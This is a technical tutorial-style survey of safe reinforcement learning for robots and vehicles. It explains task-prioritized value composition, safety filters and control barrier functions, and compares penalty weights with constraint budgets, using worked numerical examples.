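### A route round the U-shaped obstacle

Engineers may want to combine two value functions they have already trained, one for avoiding obstacles and one for reaching a goal. *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a robot whose goal is straight ahead, behind a U-shaped obstacle that opens towards the robot. If the robot always takes the action that looks best for the goal among those that avoid a collision, it drives into the U and stays there. Classical robot controllers that rank commands in this way have the same problem,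 because they resolve the conflict separately at each moment, without accounting for where the chosen actions lead.

The solution that the same group developed in Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, has three stages.

First, the robot learns each subtask separately. Training rewards it for varying its actions, as in the entropy method described earlier, so that it discovers many near-optimal ways to avoid the obstacle. The more ways it knows, the more freedom it has later to pursue the goal.

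Next, the method combines the two value functions:

Q(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a),

where c is 1 for actions within ε of the safest and 0 for all others. Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 is minus infinity, allowed actions keep their task values and forbidden ones can never win. Rietz and colleagues describe this as turning a ranked problem into one with a single reward. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that no single reward can express a strict ranking, but their rewards are finite and independent of the environment. This one is infinite for forbidden actions, and the designer can write it down only after learning Q₁.

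At this point the robot never hits the obstacle, but it still gets trapped when it starts near the middle because it learned Q₂ in a world without obstacles. The task deducts 5 points per step until the robot reaches the goal. Suppose a spot inside the U is three steps from the goal in a straight line but fifteen steps around the obstacle, while a spot beside the obstacle is ten steps away. Q₂ is −15 at the inside spot and −50 at the outside spot, so the robot heads inside.

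The final stage retrains Q₂ under the restriction, while Q₁ stays fixed. Each update considers only the allowed actions in the next state, as in lexicographic Q-learning. This excludes driving through the wall, so the value inside the U falls to −75. The value outside is now higher, and the robot goes around the U. If there are more than two subtasks, the designer repeats this stage for each one in order of priority.

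The method can retrain on recordings from the separate training instead of new experience, after deleting every step in which the robot took a forbidden action. In Rietz and colleagues' tests, robots retrained on recordings did about as well as those retrained by further driving, and both matched a conventional path planner.

They also compared the method with five alternatives. Three of these, like the ranked robot, learned to avoid the obstacle almost perfectly before they learned to reach the goal, while the other two learned both subtasks at once. Only the ranked robot had no collisions while it learned to reach the goal. Some of the others reached the goal faster by driving through the obstacle. One alternative used the same set of forbidden actions but deducted 100 points for each instead of ruling them out, and it got worse at avoiding the obstacle. In a further test, a simulated robot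 arm with nine controls had to reach a target without any joint entering a forbidden block. Adding the two value functions sent the arm through the block. Ranking them kept it out even before retraining, and retraining improved its path. These are clean tests of the idea, but the obstacles never move and Q₁ is accurate. If Q₁ wrongly rates an action as safe, a retrained robot will learn to use that action wherever it helps with the task.

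### What the tolerance means in harm

The tolerance has the same units as the safety score, which is a discounted total of whatever the designer chose to count. In the obstacle task, the safety reward deducts up to 1 point per step for being near the obstacle and at least 10 for being inside it. Rietz and colleagues trained robots with a range of tolerances:

| Tolerance ε | Obstacle | Goal |
|---|---|---|
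| 0 to 0.25 | Avoided | No progress |
| 0.63 and 1.58 | Avoided | Much better |
| 3.98 to 100 | Robot drives through | Best |

A tolerance of 3.98 was already too high to keep the robot out, though a designer might have expected any value well below 10 to work. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable value can be hard to estimate when a network learns the scores. They suggest inspecting Q₁ in a few key states and choosing an ε that excludes the actions known to be bad, which works as long as those states are representative.

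Skalse and colleagues offer a tolerance that is a percentage of the best score, for designers who don't know the scale of the reward. If the score is minus the expected cost, however, this tolerance gives the agent the most leeway in the most dangerous states. At 5%, an agent that expects a cost of 40 may add another 2, while one that expects no cost has no leeway.

Small tolerances also add up. Q₁ rates an action on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent may use its tolerance again at the next step. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss of safety is at most

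ε/(1 − γ),

and give an example that reaches this limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 1. If a crash costs 1, that is as bad as crashing immediately. Suppose every state offers a slow action with no risk and a quick one with a 1% chance of a crash. The quick action is always within the tolerance, so the robot always takes it, and after 100 steps it has crashed with a probability of 63%. To keep the total below 0.01, ε would have to be 0.0001, which may well be smaller than a neural network's errors. Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov method does the same arithmetic in reverse when it turns a total budget into an allowance for each step.

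Other algorithms use a fixed threshold in place of a tolerance. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) caps each objective's Q-values at a chosen level, so all actions above it count as equally good. The paper recommends this only for problems that can tolerate small local imperfections in the policy. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out that the earlier algorithms are heuristics without guarantees, because the relation between successive values that Q-learning relies on doesn't hold for them. They also point out that the agent sometimes never reaches its goal. They propose adjusting the policy directly to improve one objective without harming higher-ranked ones.

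### When only one action is safest

With ε = 0, the obstacle-avoiding robot made no progress towards its goal, probably because the small deduction for being near the obstacle gives almost every direction a slightly different score, leaving a single best one. Similarly, in the grid task where the safest agent earned nothing, the environment moves the agent in a random direction 10% of the time, so each extra square of distance from danger makes it a little safer.

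How much the task can influence the agent's choice therefore depends on the shape of the safety score. For the car at 30 metres, braking and coasting tie exactly because the score penalises only crashes and neither action leads to one. If the score were the smallest distance from the wall, braking would always rank first, as it does for an agent that only maximises its safety value. Exact ranking works best when the score is the same wherever the agent is safe, but randomness tends to make those scores differ.

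Safety objectives can also conflict. If the first rewards moving left and the second rewards moving right, and the agent learns them separately, no action may be acceptable to both. Training them in order avoids this because the agent learns the second objective using only actions that the first allows, so the best action for the second is always one the first allows.

The most recent work moves back towards a cost budget. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains on recorded data and alternates between two phases, one that reduces cost and one that increases reward. A version for several costs can rank avoiding collisions above following traffic rules, and both above comfort, when training a driving policy. Because both phases change the same network, an adaptive multiplier enforces a cost budget during the reward phase to keep it from undoing the reduction in cost. Safety comes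 first in the order of training, but the final policy is the solution to a constrained problem. In simulation, the method had fewer violations and better task performance than constrained methods trained on the same kind of data.

Yang and colleagues also bound how much data the method needs. The bound grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so doubling the horizon multiplies it by sixteen. The theorem's safety guarantee applies only to the policy at the end of the cost phase. For the policy the agent will use, the theorem bounds only the loss of reward. That policy's safety depends on the assumption that the reward phase preserves what the network learned before.

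## Correcting actions instead of objectives

The four approaches so far make safety part of how the agent learns its task, so a new task can require a new penalty, budget, multiplier or tolerance. But the safe set depends only on the failure set and the system's dynamics. For example, a car needs the same stopping distance whether it is delivering parcels or racing. In the fifth approach, engineers therefore work out which actions are safe, let the agent learn the task from reward alone, and install a safety filter that replaces unsafe actions.

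The case for this separation is strong. One filter can serve any number of tasks on the same machine. It checks every action, so it can rule out failure on each trajectory, whereas a cost budget limits only the average cost. It also works from the start of training, when the agent's own value estimates are least accurate. The task policy receives no safety updates that could cancel out its progress on the task. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) finds this conflict in both penalty and multiplier methods.

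### Switching and projecting

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, divide a filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for intervening. Let Q_S(s, a) be the safety value of taking action a in state s and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The least restrictive filter φ then works as a switch:

φ(s, a) = a if Q_S(s, a) ≥ 0; otherwise φ(s, a) = the action with the highest Q_S in s.

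Suppose the car's policy always coasts, and the filter checks it once a second. At 15 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, coasting would leave the car 5 metres away when it needs 10 to stop, so the filter brakes fully. A second later the car is 7.5 metres away at 5 m/s, and the filter lets it coast. After another second it has 2.5 metres left, exactly its stopping distance, and the filter brakes again.

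This alternation, called chattering, can be uncomfortable, and near the boundary it can itself cause a violation. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) explains that the filter's guarantee depends on a model of the machine that may be inaccurate for such rapid changes.

A minimal-change filter responds more gently. It projects the proposal onto the set of safe actions:

φ(s, a) = the action a′ closest to a with Q_S(s, a′) ≥ 0.

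At 15 metres, the closest safe action to coasting is braking at 2.2 metres per second squared, less than half the full force. This braking brings the car to the edge of its safe set, where the car starts braking fully until it stops at the wall. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) found in tests with human drivers that a filter designed to change the driver's actions as little as possible intervened more smoothly than a least restrictive filter and better preserved the driver's sense of control.

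A control barrier function spreads the intervention out further. It is a function h whose level set h ≥ 0 the system can always stay inside, and the filter allows h to fall by no more than k·h per second. The closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. For the car, h = d − v²/10 gives

deceleration ≥ 5(1 − kh/v).

With k = 0.5 and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter requires no braking at 30 metres, braking at 2.5 m/s² at 20 metres, and full braking at 10 metres. For many machines the condition is linear in the action, so a standard solver can find the closest permitted action within one control cycle. The drawback of this smoothness is that the filter now changes some actions that were safe.

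### Checking a proposed action

A value-based monitor looks up Q_S, or predicts the next state and looks up that state's safety value. This is fast, but an error in a value learned by a network can cause the monitor to allow a dangerous action.

A rollout-based monitor simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy. It accepts the action only if the simulated system reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still, without failing on the way. If the check fails, the monitor uses the fallback, which passed the same check one step earlier. The system therefore always has a verified path to a safe state, even if the fallback is a neural network that nobody has analysed. The monitor needs an accurate simulation, or one that covers every possible disturbance.

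A poor fallback makes this filter more cautious than it needs to be. If the car's fallback braked at only half strength, it would need 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and the filter would reject every action that left it less room at that speed. The car would stay safe, but the filter would reject actions that left it 10 to 20 metres, even though full braking could stop it in 10.

### The filtering theorem

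*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce the return an agent can eventually reach, although filters have a reputation for slowing learning and limiting performance. Here, an action is safe if every possible next state is in the safe set. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action when the system is in the safe set, and it never changes an action that is already safe.

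The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes a, the environment carries out φ(s, a), and the agent receives the reward for the action carried out. It gets no sign that a substitution has taken place. Three results follow:

1. The system never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the agent proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on the filtered one.
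3. If a policy's return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

The first result holds because each step starts in the safe set and the filter keeps the next state there. The second holds because the filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards.

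For the third, compare the equations for the best values. In the filtered environment,

V(s) = the highest expected r(s, φ(s, a)) + γV(s′) over all actions a.

For an agent restricted to safe actions,

V(s) = the highest expected r(s, a) + γV(s′) over safe actions a.

The filter φ(s, a) outputs only safe actions, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it, so the filter's possible outputs in state s are exactly the safe actions. The two maxima are therefore equal. Discounting makes each equation a contraction with a single solution, so the best values agree in every safe state. A policy in the filtered environment produces the same trajectories as its filtered version in the original environment, so the filtered version also falls short of the best value by at most ε.

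The theorem assumes a good deal:

- Every episode starts in the safe set.
- The dynamics, rewards and filter stay fixed, and rewards are bounded.
- The algorithm's own conditions for convergence, such as enough exploration, still hold when the filter chooses some of the actions.
- A perfect filter exists and the designer has it, which requires the exact safe set.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Oh and colleagues used learned approximations in their experiments, one with a value-based monitor and one with a rollout-based monitor. Only the rollout-based version prevented every violation during training.

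The first result still holds when the filter is overcautious, but the third becomes weaker. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), the final policy is optimal only among the policies that the fallback can certify. The method first trains the fallback to reach a small, verified region as quickly as possible, because a faster fallback certifies more states. It then trains the task policy through the filter.

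That method needs known dynamics. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a model of the dynamics and trains the filter to avoid both failures and situations where the model is uncertain. The filter is restrictive at first, but it can allow more actions as the agent collects data and the model becomes reliable in more situations.

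### Stalling and short-sighted corrections

The theorem covers a policy trained with its filter. Engineers often add the filter after training, and the combination can behave badly even when the policy and the filter each work as designed.

A safety filter can leave a robot stuck when it drives straight towards a target behind a round pillar. If the robot reaches the pillar head-on, its whole velocity points into the obstacle. The closest safe velocity is zero, so the filter stops the robot, and it stays there because the policy keeps proposing the same motion. A small nudge sideways frees the robot in this case, but *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres et al., 2026) describes worse ones, in which the stalling point attracts the system from a surrounding region or the system circles endlessly. A controller that would reach its target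 from anywhere without the filter may no longer do so once the filter is added.

Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by simulating the filtered system and tuning the controller and the filter's settings together. Their method removed some of the attracting stalling points while keeping the system safe. It applies to linear systems. Where an obstacle leaves a hole in the safe set, no smooth controller can remove every stalling point, and the best available outcome is a stalling point so unstable that any small disturbance moves the system away from it.

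Stalling is an extreme form of a more general weakness. The smallest change to an action may not be the best change for the task. Suppose a robot heading slightly to the right meets a long wall. The filter removes the part of its motion that points into the wall, so the robot slides to the right, even if the only door is just to its left.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a safety filter that uses a learned estimate of how much correction each action will make necessary later. The filter may change a safe action early to reduce the total amount of correction. It accounts for its own future interventions but not for the robot's reward.

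### Learning with the filter on

A more direct remedy is to train the policy with the filter on, as in the theorem. A robot that stalls then earns little reward, so it has a reason to learn a way around whatever stopped it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop proposing unsafe actions. At the edge of the car's safe set, the correction turns every proposal from coasting to almost full braking into full braking, so they all lead to the same reward and next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. An accurate critic gives all these proposals the same value, so it gives the policy no direction in which to improve. In their quadrotor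 example, a policy that started by proposing an unsafe action never came to propose a safe one, and its corrected action wasn't the best safe action either.

Engineers can instead treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and pass gradients back through the projection. Markgraf and colleagues proved that the optimal values are the same as when the filter is part of the environment. But aliasing still occurs in another form, because the projection's output doesn't change when the proposed action moves directly towards or away from the safe set. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm in this arrangement than when the filter was part of the environment, where errors in the critic can give the policy a nonzero gradient to follow.

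The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this changes the objective. If the filter is perfect, though, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the safe action itself. The penalty only makes the agent prefer that proposal to unsafe ones that the filter would correct to the same action. It can still lower return in practice, because an agent that explores at random near the edge of the safe region will trigger the filter by accident, so a large penalty encourages it to stay away from the edge.

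### A filter for doomed states

There remains the case in which no safe action exists. A car 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s has nothing to project onto. A switching filter can still fall back on the safest action, but a pure projection is undefined. FAITH, the method of Zhang and colleagues, replies to this objection and to the previous ones with four networks:

- A safety critic learns Q_S.
- A backup policy learns the safest action in each state, which the critic needs for its training targets.
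- A filter network takes the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction.
- A task policy learns from the ordinary reward, with the filter on.

The filter network learns to output the action a′ that minimises

(distance from a to a′)² + λ·max(0, δ − Q_S(s, a′)),

where δ is a small safety buffer. If the proposal is safe enough, the second term is zero and the best correction is none. If it isn't, but some other action is, a large λ makes the filter choose the nearest action that meets the buffer. If no action does, the second term is positive everywhere, and a large λ makes the filter choose the action with the mildest predicted worst violation.

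The car shows how one formula covers all these cases. Suppose that it proposes to coast, that δ = 0, and that it brakes fully after the first second. Minimising the formula gives these decelerations, in metres per second squared:

| λ | 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s (safe) | 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s (doomed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 5.0 |

With λ = 1, the filter brakes too gently at 15 metres and the car becomes doomed. With λ = 3, it makes the smallest safe correction at 15 metres but still brakes too gently at 8 metres. With λ = 10, it brakes correctly in both states. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a doomed state, the predicted worst margin is within D²/λ of the best available, where D is the largest distance between any two actions. For the car, D² is 25, so λ = 1,000 guarantees a predicted worst margin within 2.5 centimetres of the best available.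 λ is again a penalty weight, but it applies to the filter's training, not to the task reward.

In a test of the idea, a humanoid robot had to keep clear of a person. It recovered its balance after a light push, but after a hard one it gave up its balance and fell away from the person. The safety signal covered only the person's space. The robot also protected its head and hands as it fell, because the task reward penalised hard contact with either.

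FAITH meets few of the theorem's conditions. The filter changes while the task policy learns, and the safety critic learns partly from violations, so training isn't safe. Zhang and colleagues state that the optimality result holds for a perfect filter and guarantees nothing about the learned one. Training through the filter was still worthwhile, because return fell in both tasks where they trained the task policy without the filter and added it afterwards.

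### Between shaping and correcting

Training with a filter leaves the reward alone but changes what the agent learns from it. The car at the edge of its safe set, 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, shows the difference:

| Training | Learned value of coasting | Learned value of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Without a filter | 9.49 | 9.33 |
| With a perfect filter | 9.33 | 9.33 |
| With a perfect filter and a penalty of 0.01 × correction² | 9.08 | 9.33 |

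When the filter replaces coasting with braking, proposing to coast is worth only as much as braking. The filter also changes values in states where it never intervenes. At 30 metres, the car's value falls from 25.7 to 25.6, since the agent can no longer collect the reward for driving into the wall. On larger problems, the same effect leads an agent to avoid routes that the filter will later block.

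The state values are therefore the same as if training had banned unsafe actions, as a method that confines the agent to its safe set would. The action values differ, because braking and coasting are tied where the ban would leave only braking. If someone removes the filter, the values in the second row give the car no reason to brake rather than coast. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a policy trained behind a filter doesn't have the filter's guarantee on its own, so the filter has to stay on. The correction penalty in the third row makes braking worth more than coasting, and a car trained this way would brake at the edge without the filter, as long as each of its learned values was accurate to within an eighth of a point.

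## When a penalty and a constraint give the same policy

Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty for failure gives the agent the best policy under a total ban on failure. But sometimes the designer tolerates a stated amount of harm and wants the best performance at that level. Ramirez and colleagues proved that in some problems of this kind, no fixed weight on harm gives the constrained optimum.

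### With no tolerated risk, the constraint disappears

A total ban on failure is a constraint with a budget of zero. Unlike other budgets, a zero budget applies to each action separately, since an action either keeps the agent in the safe set or takes it out. A designer who knew the safe set could therefore delete every state outside it and every action that leads out of it. The car at the edge of its safe set could then only brake fully.

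Massiani and colleagues point out that the remaining problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with no constraint, so it has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

A large enough penalty indirectly rules out the same choices as a constraint. An adaptive multiplier eventually does the same. Because cost is never negative, a multiplier with a budget of zero can never fall. It rises until the violations stop, then remains constant, acting as a fixed penalty whose size was set during training.

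### With a small tolerated risk, every policy ties

Massiani and colleagues use a two-state example to show what changes when the budget is above zero. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for no reward or take a risky action. The risky action leads to the failure state, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. One step later, the agent receives a penalty p and the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.1, so the reward and the cost are each weighted by 0.1 and the penalty by 0.01. The budget for expected discounted cost is 0.01.

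If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its expected reward is 0.1θ and so is its expected cost. The constrained optimum is therefore θ = 0.1, which uses the whole budget. (This counts a single choice. If the agent can choose again at every step, the best probability is about 0.091 and the argument is the same.) The penalised score is

0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

| Probability θ | Expected cost | Score at p = 9 | Score at p = 10 | Score at p = 11 |
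|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |

Below the critical penalty of 10, the agent always fails, at ten times the permitted cost. Above it, the agent never takes the risk and earns nothing. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the risk scores the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0 or 1.

The critical penalty also does not depend on the budget. If the designer raised the budget to 0.05, the best probability would rise to 0.5, but the critical penalty would still be 10. A penalty is enough to determine the right policy only when the budget is zero, in which case any penalty above 10 works.

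### Equal values, different policies

The example is consistent with strong duality, the result that the constrained problem and its best weighted version have the same optimal value. A penalty of 10 that arrives one step late is equivalent to a multiplier of 1 on the cost. The best weighted score is zero, and adding back the multiplier times the budget gives 0.01, which equals the reward of the best policy within the budget. Strong duality guarantees this equality, but it does not guarantee that a policy with the best weighted score meets the budget.

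Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the constrained optima are always among the policies that score best at the optimal multipliers. Other policies often score equally well. If the constrained optimum is random, as it was for the delivery robot, some deterministic policy must tie with it, because the problem with fixed multipliers is unconstrained and so always has a deterministic optimal policy.

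The paper's example has three locations. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring sites, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two options by coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose the designer instead gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed reward, or weight, for each step at a site. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base and too little at the sites. If one site's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays at that site forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy scores the same.

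An adaptive multiplier doesn't solve this problem. During training, the policy switches between the extremes, as the delivery robot's did. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, if the updates never stop, the agent's behaviour over the whole run meets the requirements with probability one and earns nearly the best reward. But a policy saved at any one moment may still keep the agent at a single site.

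Their remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after deployment. The policy takes the multipliers as an extra input and is trained on many values of them. Each multiplier grows while the agent neglects the corresponding region, so it tracks how much time the agent still needs to spend there. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met the requirements. This method works well for shares of time or energy, but it is less suitable for limiting harm, because an agent can meet its long-run average by alternating between stretches that are too dangerous and stretches that are safer than necessary.

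Most convergence proofs for multiplier methods apply to a mixture, in which the agent picks at random one of the policies produced during training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this requires storing every policy and that the mixture meets the budget only on average. Any single policy may exceed it by a lot. Averaging the networks' weights does not solve the problem, because the resulting network may behave badly even if the original ones behave sensibly. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, call such averaging generally ill-defined for policy networks.

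### When the right answer doesn't even tie

In the two-state example, the constrained optimum is at least tied for best under the penalty. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which it never is. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. Since cos x falls and sin x rises over this range, the solution is the largest x that the constraint allows. For ε = 0.5, that is π/6, where cos x is 0.866.

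A fixed weight c turns the problem into minimising cos x + c·sin x. The table gives this sum at three points, with lower values being better:

| x | sin x | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π/6 (the solution) | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 1.62 |
| π/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The weighted sum is concave over the whole range, so at every weight one of the endpoints has a lower value than the solution. Minimizing the sum with a weight below 1 gives π/2, which breaks the limit. A weight above 1 gives 0, which meets the limit but has the worst possible objective. Even 0.58, the multiplier that standard theory assigns to the solution, gives π/2.

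Adapting the weight with the ordinary update also fails, because x either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at an endpoint. Ramirez and colleagues then damped the multiplier with a PI controller, a simpler version of the PID rule. With strong enough damping, x converged to the solution at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

Damping works because it is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a term (ρ/2)(sin x − ε)² to the weighted sum. The solution is a local maximum of the weighted sum, so the smallest disturbance sends x away from it. The squared term adds upward curvature there. For ε = 0.5, the solution becomes a local minimum once ρ exceeds 1.54, so x can settle.

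### Penalising only the excess

Both examples penalise all harm, including harm within the budget. A designer can instead penalise only the excess, by subtracting κ·max(0, J_C − d) from the expected reward, where J_C is the expected cost and d is the budget. In the two-state example with κ = 2, the constrained optimum scores 0.01, compared with 0 for never taking the risk and −0.08 for always taking it, so it is also the only optimum under this penalty.

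*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that this penalty is exact for convex problems whenever its weight κ exceeds the optimal multiplier, provided some solution stays strictly below the budget. Non-convex problems may need a larger weight. In the cosine example, a weight above 0.58 makes the solution a local minimum, but only a weight above 1.73 makes it the global minimum.

In the zero-risk case, the budget is zero, so all cost is excess and penalizing the excess is the same as penalizing the whole cost. Ramirez and colleagues criticize fixed weights on the whole cost but exempt penalties on the violation itself.

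The excess depends on the policy's expected total cost, so the agent can't calculate the penalty from a single step and add it to that step's reward. It has to estimate the total, and the penalty's effect on the policy jumps from zero to full strength when that estimate crosses the budget. Squaring the excess removes the jump, but the resulting policy no longer exactly matches the constrained one. With a penalty of (β/2)·excess², the two-state agent settles at a cost of 0.01 + 1/β, which is double the budget at β = 100 and still 10% over at β = 1,000. Belouadah and colleagues note that smooth penalties typically become exact only as the weight goes to infinity, and that large weights make the training signal noisier. Wolf and colleagues accept a small overshoot and choose the weight to match the accuracy they want, which lets them prove that the final policy is nearly optimal and nearly within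 its limit.

### What randomness repairs, and what networks lose

In the cosine problem, suppose the chooser may randomise. Picking 0 half the time and π/2 the other half gives an average sine of 0.5, exactly the limit, and an average cosine of 0.5, well below the 0.866 of the best single choice. Mixing these two choices in different proportions gives a straight line between the ends of the trade-off curve, and with a weight of 1, every mixture on that line is equally optimal. This makes the problem like the two-state one. However, half the draws in the even mixture have a sine of 1, twice the limit.

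In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) showed that random policies do this for constrained decision problems in general. Their proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, which records how often, with discounting, the agent takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a third policy that has exactly those frequencies. In an even mixture, if one policy visits a state nine times as often as the other, its choices there count nine times as much.

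Mixing two policies therefore mixes their rewards and costs in the same proportions. This makes the plot of the best reward against the budget concave, meaning it never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. For the delivery robot, the plot is a straight line from 7 points at a budget of 20 to 12 points at a budget of 40. Strong duality holds if the plot is concave and some policy has a cost strictly below the budget. No policy can meet the second condition when the budget is zero, because costs can't be negative, so the zero-risk result needed a separate proof.

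Neural networks can represent only some policies, so a gap may reopen. Paternain and colleagues bound it by

(B₀ + ΛB)·ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest reward and the largest constraint signal per step, and Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tightened problem. Here ε is the approximation error: for any policy, the network must be able to match its action probabilities in every state to within a total difference of ε. With B₀, B and Λ all equal to 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

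The bound is reassuring only if ε is small, and Paternain and colleagues concede that it often isn't. Most policy networks output a single bell curve over actions, which can't put half its probability on each of two distant actions. If the curve is narrow, the network in effect picks a single number, as in the cosine problem, and the hollow returns. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap almost vanished when each weighted problem was solved exactly. It grew when the policy had to treat larger blocks of the map alike, and with the largest blocks the agent failed to learn the task.

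### What an entropy bonus changes

Many algorithms use an entropy bonus whose size depends on the temperature α. With this bonus, the exact result for zero risk no longer holds, but the bonus also breaks the ties that cause problems when the budget is non-zero.

In the zero-risk case, a finite penalty can then make unsafe actions rare but can't rule them out. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues also proved that a large enough penalty brings the policy as close as the designer likes to the policy that would be best, with the entropy bonus included, if unsafe actions were banned outright. Even so, an agent that has one unsafe action available at every step and takes it with a probability of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of leaving the safe set within 100 steps.

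In return, the policy stays away from the boundary, as in the pendulum test. A grid with a cliff along part of the bottom edge and a target on the right illustrates why. With a fence along the cliff, an agent in the middle of the grid has four moves, but an agent beside the cliff has only three. The most entropy available beside the cliff is therefore ln 3 (1.10) instead of ln 4 (1.39). This lowers the value of the squares near the cliff and, to a lesser degree, of the squares that lead to them. As the temperature rises, the most likely path moves away from the edge and takes longer to reach the target. An agent that maximizes only entropy and starts on the left heads for the far corner and may never reach the target.

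A large enough penalty can give the same policy as a constraint. In the researchers' experiments, the policy also tended to keep some distance from the boundary of the safe region, but their theorems don't guarantee this.

With a non-zero budget, the bonus gives each penalty a single best policy. If the two-state agent earns an entropy bonus on its one choice with α = 0.01, its best probability of taking the risk is

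θ = 1/(1 + exp((0.01p − 0.1)/α)).

This falls smoothly from 0.5 at a penalty of 10 to 0.1 at about 12.2 and 0.007 at 15. A fixed penalty of about 12.2 therefore gives the constrained optimum. But the right penalty now depends on the temperature and the budget, so training still has to find it.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use this effect to prove that the last policy of a multiplier method is nearly optimal and nearly within budget. The number of policy updates in their proof grows roughly as the inverse error to the power of 3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. The proof covers small problems and simple policies built on fixed features, but not deep networks. The same group's augmented Lagrangian method instead breaks the tie with its squared term. On simulated robots with neural policies, it performed about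 as well as established constrained methods, so the stronger theory has not yet clearly improved performance.

### Telling the cases apart

The zero-risk result requires states from which the agent can avoid failure with certainty. Such states can exist even with random disturbances. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold under such disturbances if there is a set of states the agent can stay in whatever the disturbance. If no such set exists, they recommend a non-zero risk limit and expect a penalty to make the policy worse.

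A designer can first train an agent only to minimise cost. If the cost falls to zero from every starting state that matters, a total ban is realistic and a penalty is a reasonable tool. If the cost levels off above zero, either the training has failed or some harm is unavoidable. If harm is unavoidable, the designer needs a budget above that level.

To check a total ban next, the designer can find a penalty at which violations stop, make it several times larger, and retrain. In theory, the best return and the best policy should stay the same. If the return falls, the designer can score the earlier policy under the new penalty. If the earlier policy scores higher than the new one, the larger penalty has only made training harder. Otherwise, the earlier policy probably still risked violations, and the new one earns less reward in exchange for a lower risk.

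For a non-zero budget, a plot of cost against penalty weight shows whether a fixed weight can meet the budget exactly. Some fixed weight will work if the cost passes smoothly through the budget, but none will if it jumps from one side to the other. A coarse sweep can make a steep slope look like a jump, so it helps to test more weights inside the gap. Theory offers no easier test because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, checking whether the trade-off curve has a hollow at the required level means solving the constrained problem there.

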